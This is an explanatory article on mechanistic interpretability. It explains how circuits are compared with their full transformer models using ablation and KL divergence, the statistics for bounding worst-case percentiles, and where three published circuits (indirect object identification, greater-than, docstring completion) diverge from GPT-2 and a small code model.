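# Searching for inputs on which a circuit and its full model disagree

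## What is a circuit, and how is it compared with the full model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. Much of the field is about circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers claim explains how the whole network does one narrow task, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. If the claim is true, someone who wants to understand how the network does that task can study a few dozen components and ignore the rest.

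Researchers usually test such a claim by neutralising everything outside the circuit, running the circuit on many prompts from the task, and checking how well its answers match the full model's on average. The average match can be good even when the circuit goes badly wrong on particular prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for such prompts for three published circuits. Two of the circuits failed severely on ordinary inputs from their own tasks, but the third did much better.

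What counts as a failure depends on what replaces the neutralised components and how one measures the distance between the circuit's answer and the full model's.

### A transformer as a graph

The networks are transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. A transformer takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. At each position in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The stream starts as an embedding, which represents the token and its position. The components of each layer then read the stream and add their output to it.

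There are two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions: a head computes a weight for each earlier position and copies over a weighted mix of what it finds there. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the numbers at one position at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a sum:

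$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are the outputs of the heads and the MLP in layer $k$. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step. The model turns the final stream into one score per token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

Components only add to the residual stream, so the output of a head in layer 3 is still a separate term in the sum that layer 9 reads. Researchers can therefore redraw the model as a graph. Its nodes are the embedding, the heads, the MLPs and the output, and an edge runs from each node to every later one.

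In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) report 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Each head reads the residual stream three times, as a query and a key, which together set the attention weights, and as a value, which supplies the content. A head in the second layer has 14 sources (the embedding, the 12 heads of the first layer and its MLP) with three edges from each, so it has 42 incoming edges. Of the total, 31,320 edges lead into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output.

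A circuit $C$ is a subset of the nodes or edges of the full model $M$. If we keep a whole attention head as a node, we keep everything it sends to later components. Keeping only some of its edges is a stronger claim, because it means that the head's output matters to some later components and makes no difference to others.

### Neutralising everything else

Ablating an edge means choosing a replacement for the value it carries, because the node at the far end sums its inputs and must still receive a value. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso use resample ablation, which takes the replacement from a run on another prompt.

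The procedure compares the circuit with the full model on a prompt called the clean input, $x$. A second prompt, the patch input $\tilde{x}$, supplies the replacement activity. Some papers call it the corrupted input. If the clean input is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the patch input might be the same sentence with its names replaced by three unrelated ones.

To run the circuit, we first run the full model on the patch prompt $\tilde{x}$ and record every node's output. We then run the model on the clean prompt $x$, adjusting the input to each node $Y$ before $Y$ computes. For each edge into $Y$ that is outside the circuit, we subtract $X(x)$, the contribution of the edge's source node $X$ on the clean prompt, and add $X(\tilde{x})$, its recorded contribution on the patch prompt. We leave the circuit's own edges unchanged. Because the input to $Y$ is a sum,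 this swap changes what $Y$ receives from $X$ without changing what $X$ sends to other nodes. The output probabilities of this run are the circuit's answer, $C(x, \tilde{x})$. An ordinary run on $x$ gives the full model's answer, $M(x)$.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov write the same operation as one formula. The input to a node $v$ becomes

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} i_e \, z_u + (1 - i_e)\, z'_u$$

with $i_e$ equal to 1 if the edge $e$ is in the circuit and 0 if it is not, $z_u$ the output of node $u$ on the current run, and $z'_u$ its recorded output on the patch input. "On the current run" matters: a node inside the circuit may already have received some patched inputs, in which case its own output is no longer what it would have been in an undisturbed run. With every edge in the circuit, the formula gives back the full model on $x$. With none, it gives the full model on $\tilde{x}$. A real circuit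 lies somewhere in between, and since it usually contains a small share of the edges, most of the network is working on the wrong prompt. The circuit has to produce the right answer against that pull.

Two common alternatives are mean ablation and zero ablation. Mean ablation replaces the activity with an average over many inputs, which removes what varies between prompts and keeps what is constant. Zero ablation sets the activity to 0, a value the network may never produce in normal use. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average as a fixed offset. The same circuit can score quite differently under different ablations.

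### From two answers to one number

Both $M(x)$ and $C(x, \tilde{x})$ are lists of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso measure the gap between them with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(M(x) \,\|\, C(x,\tilde{x})\right) = \sum_t M_t \ln \frac{M_t}{C_t}$$

The measure is the sum over all tokens $t$ of $M_t \log(M_t / C_t)$, where $M_t$ is the model's probability for the token and $C_t$ is the circuit's. It is zero if the two lists of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

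Suppose the right next token is "Mary", the full model gives it a probability of 0.9, and the circuit gives it 0.01. Lump all other tokens together, so that they get 0.1 from the model and 0.99 from the circuit. Then

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.01} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.99} \approx 4.05 - 0.23 = 3.82 \text{ nats.}$$

If the circuit had given "Mary" a probability of 0.5, the result would have been 0.37 nats. The measure is therefore largest when the model is confident and the circuit gives the model's answer almost no probability. Swapping the model and circuit in the original example changes the result from 3.82 to 2.22 nats. The 3.82 is a lower bound, because any disagreement over how to divide the remaining probability among the other tokens would add to it.

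A circuit can diverge widely from the full model and still give the right answer. For example, a model might assign the right token a probability of 0.99, while the circuit assigns it 0.1 and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of other tokens. The circuit still ranks the right token first, but its divergence from the model is more than 2 nats.

Most work on circuits scores something narrower: one behaviour, averaged over a dataset. For the sentence about Mary and John, a natural score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's output matches the full model's under a stated metric and ablation, and to compare tasks whose scores have different ranges, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov normalise it as a ratio:

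$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

Here $m$ is the circuit's score, $b$ the full model's score on clean inputs, and $b'$ the full model's score on the patch inputs. A value of 1 means that the circuit scores the same as the full model on clean inputs, and 0 means that it scores no better than the full model does on the patch inputs. If the full model scores 3.5 on clean inputs and 0 on patch inputs, a circuit that scores 2.8 has a faithfulness of 0.8. The ratio can also go above 1 or below 0, which makes it harder to interpret.

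Averaging over prompts can hide large errors. If a full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on every prompt, and a circuit has 5.5 on half of them and 1.5 on the other half, the circuit is off by 2 on every prompt but its normalised faithfulness is a perfect 1. Errors in KL divergence cannot cancel like this because KL divergence is never negative, but a mean can still hide a rare large value. For example, 99 prompts at 0.1 nats and one at 10 nats average about 0.2. The maximum and the high percentiles should therefore be checked as well as the mean.

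### Three circuits and their claimed algorithms

**Indirect object identification** is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues studied it in GPT-2 small, using prompts generated from 15 templates (sentence frames with slots for names, places and objects). They proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left.

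Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes, and three of the classes do most of the work:

- Duplicate token heads are active at the second "John" and attend to the first one. They signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
- S-inhibition heads ("S" is for the subject, John) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads, at the end of the sentence, attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

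Two further classes, previous token heads and induction heads, detect the repetition in another way. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues could only guess why. They found the last class, backup name movers, by accident. When they knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight of these backup heads took over.

The full model has a mean logit difference of 3.56 and ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts. With the other heads mean-ablated and every MLP left running, the circuit's mean logit difference comes within 0.46 of the full model's, or 87% of its performance. Wang and colleagues' own evidence suggests that this figure probably doesn't mean much. A cruder circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the circuit they settled on,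 but knocking out random sets of heads readily showed that the cruder circuit was incomplete.

They also searched for the sets of heads whose removal would make their circuit and the full model differ most, and found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the whole effect. This literature therefore included worst-case search from early on, but the search was over components, and the results were still averaged over prompts.

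*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) introduces the **greater-than** task, also for GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit number above 32 is a good continuation. The patch input has 01 as the last two digits of the first year. On this input, a component that raises the probability of every year after the starting year will do so for almost all two-digit endings, which makes its contribution to the task easy to spot.

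In the claimed algorithm, seven heads in the middle and later layers attend to the starting year and pass it on to the last position. The MLPs of the last four layers then raise the model's scores for later years, though the first of the four acts mostly through the other three. Hanna and colleagues could not say conclusively how the MLPs do this. In the one MLP they examined closely, no single neuron computes greater-than, but the ten most important neurons together roughly compute it.

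They scored the task by the probability on valid years minus the probability on invalid ones. The full model scores 81.7%. When everything outside the circuit runs on the 01 prompts, the score is 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original. The reverse experiment, with the circuit on 01 prompts and the rest on clean ones, gives −36.6%, so the model cannot do the task without the circuit. A second measure, the jump in probability from the year just before the starting year to the year just after it, was 8% for the circuit and 6% for the full model. The circuit's higher score here is a small mismatch, because the circuit is supposed to describe the full model.

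**Docstring completion** is about Python code. A docstring is the text under the first line of a function that describes its parameters, and the task is to name the parameter that comes next. An example in the form that the task uses:

```
def send(self, host, port, user, title, body, date):
    """letter office morning

    :param user: river chair
    :param title: stone lamp
    :param
```

The correct continuation is `body`. In 2023, Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak described the circuit in a four-layer transformer with attention heads and no MLPs. The model answered correctly about 75% of the time on their simplest version of the task.

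The algorithm they propose is a lookup. Early heads move information along the function's first line, so that the position of `body` contains information about the parameter just before it, `title`. At the final position, one of these heads also finds the parameter most recently described in the docstring, again `title`, and copies information about it there. Two heads in the last layer, the argument movers, match the information about `title` at these two positions and copy `body` to the output.

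A model could also solve the simplest version by counting lines, or by ruling out the names that the docstring has already used. Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure that this model does at least the first of these as well. They added extra parameters to the function's first line so that neither shortcut would work, which isolates the lookup but lowered the model's accuracy to 56%. They reported that their circuit recovered at most about half of the model's performance. According to *Docstring official*, a documentation page for code that reproduces the circuit, Heimersheim and Janiak tested the circuit by patching whole heads, not the specific edges they had identified. An edge-by-edge test, like the one that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso run, is therefore stricter than theirs.

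### Circuit discovery in 2026

Researchers traced all three circuits largely by hand, one component at a time, in models that are tiny by present standards. Much of this work has since become automatic, as Barez and colleagues describe. ACDC, a method from 2023, starts at the output and works backwards through the graph, patching one edge at a time and discarding it if the task score barely changes. This takes a run of the model for each edge. Edge attribution patching estimates every edge's effect at once, by multiplying the difference between clean and patch activity by a gradient (the rate at which the score changes with that activity). It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

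The shortcut can fail when the gradient is zero at the clean input but a larger change would matter. In 2024, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs, which found more faithful circuits on many tasks. Other methods train a mask over the graph by gradient descent. They tend to find sparser circuits but are more sensitive to the training settings.

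A second line of work draws a graph for a single prompt instead of looking for one circuit per task. Circuit Tracer, a method from 2025, does this by replacing the model's MLPs with trained substitutes built from more readable units. The substitutes only approximate the original MLPs, so the graph may miss part of the mechanism.

Recent work still uses the old tasks. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and reports that the model is 79.7% accurate. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%, presumably because it is easier for "Mary" to score higher than "John" alone than to score higher than every other token. The circuit is also so well known that an AI agent that appears to discover it may just be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main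 classes of heads, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

Better methods for finding circuits have not produced circuits that fully explain a behaviour. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. To find one circuit for a whole task, the standard methods still combine scores across prompts to reduce the noise from single examples, so they treat a prompt on which the circuit fails as part of that noise.

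## How does random sampling estimate a circuit's worst case?

A mean can hide rare large errors, so the circuit with the lower mean divergence can have the larger worst-case error. Suppose circuit A diverges from the full model by 0.1 nats on 99% of inputs and by 8 nats on the other 1%, while circuit B diverges by 0.2 nats on every input. A has the lower mean, 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 8 = 0.179 nats, but its maximum is forty times B's. If the full model is certain of the next token, a divergence of 8 nats means the circuit gives that token a probability of about 1 in 3,000.

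A may still be the better circuit for someone who wants a rough account of what the model usually does, but B is better for someone who wants to conclude from the circuit that the model never does a certain thing. A's bad inputs only show up above the 99th percentile. The 95th percentile, the value that 95% of inputs do not exceed, is 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, so A looks better by that measure, as it does by the mean.

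Like circuit A, real circuits with a good average score can score very badly on single prompts, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) report in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They mostly blame the definition of the normalised faithfulness ratio, not the circuits.

### Drawing and ranking a million pairs

A circuit's output depends on both the clean input and the patch input, so each sample is a pair of prompts. For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso draw 1,000 clean inputs and 1,000 patch inputs at random. They use the same prompt distributions as the 2023 work on ACDC, which fill each slot of a template with a word chosen uniformly from a fixed list. They then run the circuit on all one million pairs of clean and patch inputs and compute the KL divergence from the full model for each pair.

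The original datasets were stricter about which prompts could be paired. In indirect object identification, they used matched pairing, where the patch input had the same place and object as the clean input and differed only in its names. Mixed pairing combines every clean input with every patch input, so a sentence about a kiss at a house can get its replacement activity from a sentence about a drink in a garden. For comparison, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also drew a million matched pairs for each task, this time independently of one another.

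For each set of a million divergences, the researchers report the mean, the standard deviation, percentiles up to the 99.99th, and the maximum. For the ten worst pairs, they also list the three tokens that the model and the circuit each consider most likely. These tokens show whether a large divergence reflects a wrong answer or only a less confident one. Since a pattern in ten examples may be chance, they then use the full million to compare the high percentiles for each value of a slot, such as each object or place.

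They call this an adversarial evaluation, but the method samples ordinary prompts and ranks them. In machine learning, the term usually suggests constructing inputs to make a system fail, for example by changing a prompt step by step in whatever direction increases the error. The "worst case" here is only the worst pair in the sample, and a search that optimises the inputs might find something worse.

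### From a sample to a bound on a percentile

Let $x_p$ be the true $p$-th percentile of the divergence, with $p$ as a fraction, so that a random pair's divergence is below $x_p$ with probability $p$. We want a sample estimate of $x_p$ that is unlikely to be too low, because underestimating it makes the circuit look safer than it is.

Take $n$ independent draws and sort them from smallest to largest. The obvious estimate of the 95th percentile from 1,000 draws is the 950th value, but this falls below the true percentile slightly more than half the time. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore add a safety margin $\epsilon$ and use the value at rank

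$$k = \lceil (p+\epsilon)\, n \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value $\hat{x}_p$. Their Proposition 2.1 gives the probability that it is high enough:

$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = F_{\mathrm{Binom}}(k-1;\, n,\, p) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

$F_{\mathrm{Binom}}(k-1;\, n,\, p)$ is the probability of getting at most $k-1$ heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$.

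To prove this, call a draw "low" if it falls below $x_p$. Each draw is low with probability $p$, independently of the others, so the number of low draws $Y$ has the same distribution as the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The estimate is the $k$-th smallest draw, so it is too low exactly when at least $k$ draws are low. It is therefore high enough exactly when $Y \le k-1$, and the probability of that is the sum above.

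The argument makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which matters because nobody knows in advance whether a circuit's divergences have a thin tail or a second hump like circuit A's. The equality holds only if ties are impossible, and prompts built from short word lists do repeat. But ties can only raise the probability that the estimate is high enough, so the formula is still a lower bound on that probability.

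The smallest useful case has $n = 59$, $p = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.04$. The rank is 0.99 × 59 = 58.41, which rounds up to 59, so the estimate is simply the largest value in the sample. It is too low only if all 59 draws land in the bottom 95% of the distribution. The probability of that is $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$, so

$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = 1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.95.$$

Comparing a circuit with its full model on 59 random pairs gives 95% confidence that, on at least 95% of all pairs, the two diverge by no more than they do on the worst of the 59. With 58 pairs, the confidence is just under 95%.

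Engineers have used this rule for decades. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) traces it to the statistician Samuel Wilks in 1941. The German nuclear safety institute introduced it to reactor safety at the start of the 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017). PNNL, a national laboratory in the United States, applies it to decontaminated buildings. Its *Nonparametric (Distribution-Free) Tolerance Limits* describes a procedure in which a building passes if the largest measurement is below the permitted level.

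### The price of a tighter estimate

The largest value in a sample is a crude estimate because it can lie far above the percentile it is meant to bound. A smaller margin $\epsilon$ gives a lower-ranked estimate, closer to the true percentile, but requires more draws for the same confidence. For the 99th percentile at 95% confidence, Blatman and colleagues list a sample size of 299 when the maximum is the estimate. With a margin of 0.005, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso need 1,049 draws and use the sixth-largest value as the estimate.

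They also derive two simpler formulas that show how the confidence grows with $n$. One uses the Chernoff bound:

$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) \ge 1 - \exp\left(-n\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\mathrm{Bern}(p+\epsilon) \,\|\, \mathrm{Bern}(p)\right)\right)$$

$\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ stands for one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The KL divergence in this formula is between two coins and has nothing to do with the circuit's divergence from the model. The other formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

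$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) \ge 1 - \exp(-2n\epsilon^2)$$

The paper's appendix gives the exponent as $-n\epsilon^2$ instead of $-2n\epsilon^2$. That bound is correct but weaker than necessary, and the paper's sample sizes match $-2n\epsilon^2$.

Both formulas follow from the proposition because they limit how often the number of low draws can exceed its expected value by the margin. They differ greatly in how far their guarantees fall below the exact probability. In the example with 59 draws, the exact probability is 0.95, while the Chernoff formula guarantees 0.77 and the Hoeffding formula only 0.17. The table gives the number of draws each formula requires.

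| Percentile | Confidence | Margin $\epsilon$ | Exact | Chernoff | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 0.95 | 0.04 | 59 | 122 | 937 |
| 95th | 0.95 | 0.01 | 1,282 | 2,659 | 14,979 |
| 99th | 0.95 | 0.005 | 1,049 | 1,937 | 59,915 |
| 99.9th | 0.999 | 0.0005 | 31,236 | 44,987 | 13,815,511 |

In the last row, Hoeffding's inequality gives more than 400 times as many draws as necessary. Because the bound doesn't depend on $p$, it must hold even for a fair coin, the most variable kind. At the 99.9th percentile, the coin lands heads almost every time, so the count varies very little. A computer can evaluate the exact sum in an instant, so there is no practical reason to plan an experiment with either approximation.

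### A million pairs from two thousand prompts

The proposition assumes independent draws, but the million mixed pairs are not independent, because each clean input and each patch input appears in 1,000 of them.

Suppose one kind of patch input makes up 1 in 1,000 of the task's prompts and ruins the circuit's answer whatever the clean input is. A random set of 1,000 patch inputs contains none of this kind with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, and then the million pairs include no such failure. If the set contains one, a thousand pairs fail together. A million independent pairs would include close to a thousand failures nearly every time. The mixed sample's 99.9th percentile therefore depends on which patch inputs were drawn much more than its size suggests. This can happen in practice, as in the docstring results, where seven of the ten worst pairs share a single patch input.

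For this reason, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso treat the million pairs as if they were 1,000 independent samples. With that sample size, a margin of 0.01 gives 92% confidence for the 95th percentile, and a margin of 0.005 gives 93% for the 99th. They say this understates the true precision, which is plausible. Using each clean input once and each patch input once would give 1,000 independent pairs, and the full million in effect averages over all such pairings.

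However, the fallback doesn't extend to the far tail. The largest of 1,000 independent draws reaches the true 99.9th percentile only 63% of the time, and the true 99.99th percentile only about 10%. The paper reports both percentiles for the mixed pairs. These figures describe the sample accurately, but the proposition gives little assurance that a new sample would produce similar values.

The confidence calculation suits the matched pairs better because they are independent. With a million pairs and a margin of 0.0005, the confidence is 98.9% for the 95th percentile. The paper gives practically 100% for the 99th, 99.9th and 99.99th. The calculation for the 99.99th contains an error, because 0.9999 + 0.0005 is more than 1 and the rank therefore lies beyond the end of the sample. With a smaller margin of $\epsilon = 0.00005$, the estimate is the 999,950th value, and the probability that it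 is at least the true 99.99th percentile is still above 99.9999%.

Mixed pairing has one advantage for finding failures. Suppose a circuit fails only when the clean input has one feature and the patch input has another, and each feature occurs in 1% of prompts. One pair in 10,000 then fails. A thousand independent pairs would usually miss this, but 1,000 clean and 1,000 patch inputs should include about ten of each, which gives 100 failing pairs when every clean input is paired with every patch input. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 such samples would contain no failure.

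### Failures that sampling misses

If the failure depends on the clean input alone, the combinations are no help. A failure on 1 clean input in 10,000 escapes 1,000 independent draws with probability

$$0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905,$$

or about 90% of the time, and this is just as true when each of those 1,000 inputs meets 1,000 different patch inputs. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once, we would need about 30,000 clean inputs. As a rule of thumb, the number of draws should be three divided by the frequency of the failure. More sampling moves the blind spot without removing it: a million independent pairs miss a failure that affects 1 pair in 10 million about 90% of the time.

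A bound on a percentile also doesn't limit the divergence on inputs above that percentile, and KL divergence itself has no upper limit. Circuit A satisfies the claim that 95% of inputs diverge by at most 0.1 nats, and would still satisfy it if its bad inputs diverged by 80 nats instead of 8.

The largest value in a sample is a poor guide to the true maximum. Pál and Makai (2005) show this with a simulation in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*. They drew 58 values from a skewed distribution whose true 95th percentile was 27.73, and the largest was about 45. They then drew 1,000 more samples of 58. The largest value exceeded the true percentile in 949 of them, almost exactly as the formula predicts, so the rule worked as a bound on the percentile. But the largest value was higher than 45 in 224 of the samples, and it reached 132 in one. Before anyone draws two samples of the same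 size, the chance that the second will have the larger maximum is one half, whatever the distribution.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's figures include a discrepancy of this sort. For matched pairs in indirect object identification, the summary statistics give a maximum of 8.83 nats, but the list of the ten worst pairs starts at 7.07. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though using separate random samples for the two figures could account for it. Averages also vary between samples, especially small ones. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses 200 test prompts per version of a task, and its median allowance for resampling noise is 5.6 percentage points of faithfulness.

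One way to estimate the worst case beyond a random sample is to extrapolate from the sample's highest values. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for harmful answers from language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured how likely each of 100 to 1,000 test questions was to produce a harmful answer, fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities on a transformed scale, and extended it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

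The same could be tried on circuit divergences, but it relies on the rare inputs continuing a trend already visible in the common ones. If a sample from circuit A missed the bad 1%, it would contain only values of 0.1, and extrapolating from them would not predict a divergence of 8. Divergences may well follow this pattern if a circuit fails because some component outside it becomes active only in unusual contexts.

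Another option is importance sampling, which *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes as drawing more of the inputs that are likely to cause failures, then reweighting them so that the estimate still applies to the original distribution. The paper warns that this causes many failures during testing, which can be dangerous with an AI agent that acts in the world. Testing a circuit doesn't carry that danger, because a failure is only a wrong output. However, it is hard to know beforehand which prompts are likely to cause failures.

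These estimates apply only to the distribution that supplied the prompts. Jones and colleagues distinguish two reasons a test can miss a failure: the test is too small, or the inputs in later use are of a different kind. The indirect object prompts offer only eight objects: a ring, a kiss, a bone, a basketball, a computer, a necklace, a drink and a snack. Even a million independent draws from them would give us no information about a sentence in which John gives Mary a letter. Covering every input in some wider range would require a mathematical proof about the circuit and the model rather than a larger sample of the same prompts.

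## On which inputs did the three published circuits fail?

On some inputs, the circuits for indirect object identification and docstring completion give almost no probability to the full model's answer. The greater-than circuit comes much closer to its model. The table gives the divergences, in nats, that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso report for a million pairs per row.

| Circuit | Pairing | Mean | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
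|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Matched | 0.59 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Indirect object | Mixed | 5.15 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | Mixed | 3.91 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | Mixed | 2.09 | 4.63 | 5.31 |

The matched rows deserve more weight because they are closer to the conditions under which the circuits were first tested, and because several of the mixed divergences look too large for the predictions listed beside them.

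If the full model is certain of its answer, a divergence of $d$ nats means that the circuit gives that answer a probability of $e^{-d}$. At the matched maximum, this probability is 55% for greater-than, about 1 in 6,800 for indirect object identification, and about 1 in 21,000 for docstring completion.

The indirect object circuit is usually close to the model but occasionally very far from it. Half of its matched pairs diverge by less than 0.42 nats and 99% by less than 2.49, while only about 100 in a million diverge by more than 5.34. The docstring circuit matches the model only roughly, even on ordinary pairs. Its median divergence is 1.11 nats, at which the circuit would give a probability of 33% to an answer the model is sure of. One pair in twenty exceeds 3.29 nats, at which that probability would be less than 4%. This is not very surprising, since Heimersheim and Janiak had reported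 that their circuit recovered at most about half of the model's performance.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also express the worst cases in standard deviations from the mean: 15.47 for indirect object identification, 9.19 for docstring completion and 8.47 for greater-than. This measure can make a small gap look large. The greater-than maximum is almost as many standard deviations from the mean as the docstring maximum, but the standard deviation for greater-than is only 0.06 nats, so the gap is still small.

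### The indirect object circuit names the giver

The worst matched pair listed for indirect object identification has a clean input that begins "Then, Stephen and Jacob had a lot of fun at the house" and ends "Jacob gave a necklace to". The full model's top prediction is "Stephen", with 28 times the probability of its second prediction, "the". The circuit's top prediction is "Jacob", with nearly 700 times the probability of its second prediction. The divergence is 7.07 nats.

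In all ten of the worst matched pairs, the model outputs the recipient's name, while the circuit repeats the giver's. In eight of the ten, the circuit is more confident in its wrong answer than the model is in its right one, as measured by the answer's lead over the second choice.

The claimed algorithm should prevent this error by discarding any name that occurs twice. The logit difference averages 3.56 in the full model. For the circuit on this pair, it is at most −6.69, because "Stephen" isn't among the circuit's three most likely tokens.

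Chance overlaps between names may explain some of these failures. The patch input for Stephen and Jacob begins "Then, Jacob and Kelly", so the activity from outside the circuit carries the giver's name at the position where the clean input has the recipient's. The same overlap occurs in two more of the ten pairs, with Rachel in one and Joseph in the other. The listed prompts contain more than 50 different names, so if the names were drawn evenly, this overlap should occur in fewer than 2% of pairs, far below the three in ten seen here.

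But in the other seven pairs, the giver's name doesn't appear in the patch input, and the circuit still repeats it. Rachel is the giver in three of those seven pairs and in four of all ten, also much more often than chance would suggest. Some names may be harder for the circuit than others. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso broke down their results by object and place, but a breakdown by name might show more.

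An earlier test also suggested that the circuit does badly on some individual prompts. A researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reported it in a comment on *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, a companion post to Wang and colleagues' paper. The test used causal scrubbing, which replaces activity that should be irrelevant under a hypothesis with activity from other inputs. With all the MLPs left in place, the average logit difference fell to 1.85, half its original value, with a standard deviation of 2.13. If the logit differences follow a bell curve, the scrubbed model preferred the giver on about a fifth of prompts. Causal scrubbing is a harsher test than resample ablation, so this doesn't conflict with the much rarer failures in the matched sample.

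Mixed pairing produces a different error. The pair with the largest divergence combines the clean input "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with the patch input "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". The model predicts "Tiffany", while the circuit's top three tokens are "them", "the" and "Daniel". The token "them" would sensibly complete the patch input, where Daniel gives a drink to two other people. The circuit's top prediction is "them" in eight of the ten worst mixed pairs and the correct name in the other two.

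In these eight cases, the activity from the patch input seems to have overwhelmed the circuit. The circuit's preference is also weak. In the worst pair, "them" is only 1.5 times as likely as "the". But in the matched failures, the circuit's preference is usually strong and its answer comes from the clean input.

The two lists also differ in wording. In every matched example people "had a lot of fun at" a place, and in every mixed example they "went to" one. If each sample used only one of these templates, some of the difference between the matched and mixed figures could come from the wording rather than the pairing.

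### Kisses, necklaces and basketballs

The dataset offers eight objects, and only four of them appear in the clean inputs of the worst pairs:

| Object in the clean input | Ten worst matched pairs | Ten worst mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Kiss | 4 | 4 |
| Necklace | 3 | 2 |
| Ring | 1 | 0 |
| Basketball | 2 | 4 |
| Bone, computer, drink, snack | 0 | 0 |

If objects made no difference, each would appear 1.25 times in ten pairs on average. The matched column is the better evidence because its ten clean inputs are all different. Eight of them contain a kiss, a necklace or a ring. If we had chosen those three objects in advance, the probability of eight or more by chance would be about 0.8%. But we grouped the objects after seeing the results, so the evidence is weaker than that number suggests.

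The ten pairs in the mixed column contain only six different clean inputs. The four pairs with a kiss all use the same clean input, in which Justin gives a kiss to Erica at the house. Each combines it with a different patch input. Five of the ten pairs share the patch input about Samuel, Adam and Daniel.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also drew three sets of heatmaps from the full million mixed pairs. The sets cover combinations of the clean object and the clean place, the clean object and the patch object, and the clean place and the patch place. Each set shows the 99.9th percentile, the 99.99th percentile and the maximum for every combination. They found that the high percentiles vary considerably with the object and the place. They report that the circuit does especially badly on romantic objects such as the kiss and the necklace, and also does badly on some other objects and some combinations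 of object and place.

Each of the eight objects appears in about 125 of the 1,000 clean inputs, which is a reasonable number for comparing objects. Comparisons between combinations of object and place are less reliable. The listed prompts mention at least six places, so an average combination has at most about 21 clean inputs, and one very bad input, such as the one about Erica and Justin, can determine the maximum for its combination.

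Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso hypothesize that romance is what matters about these objects. They have not shown which components would be responsible and leave the search for a mechanism to future work.

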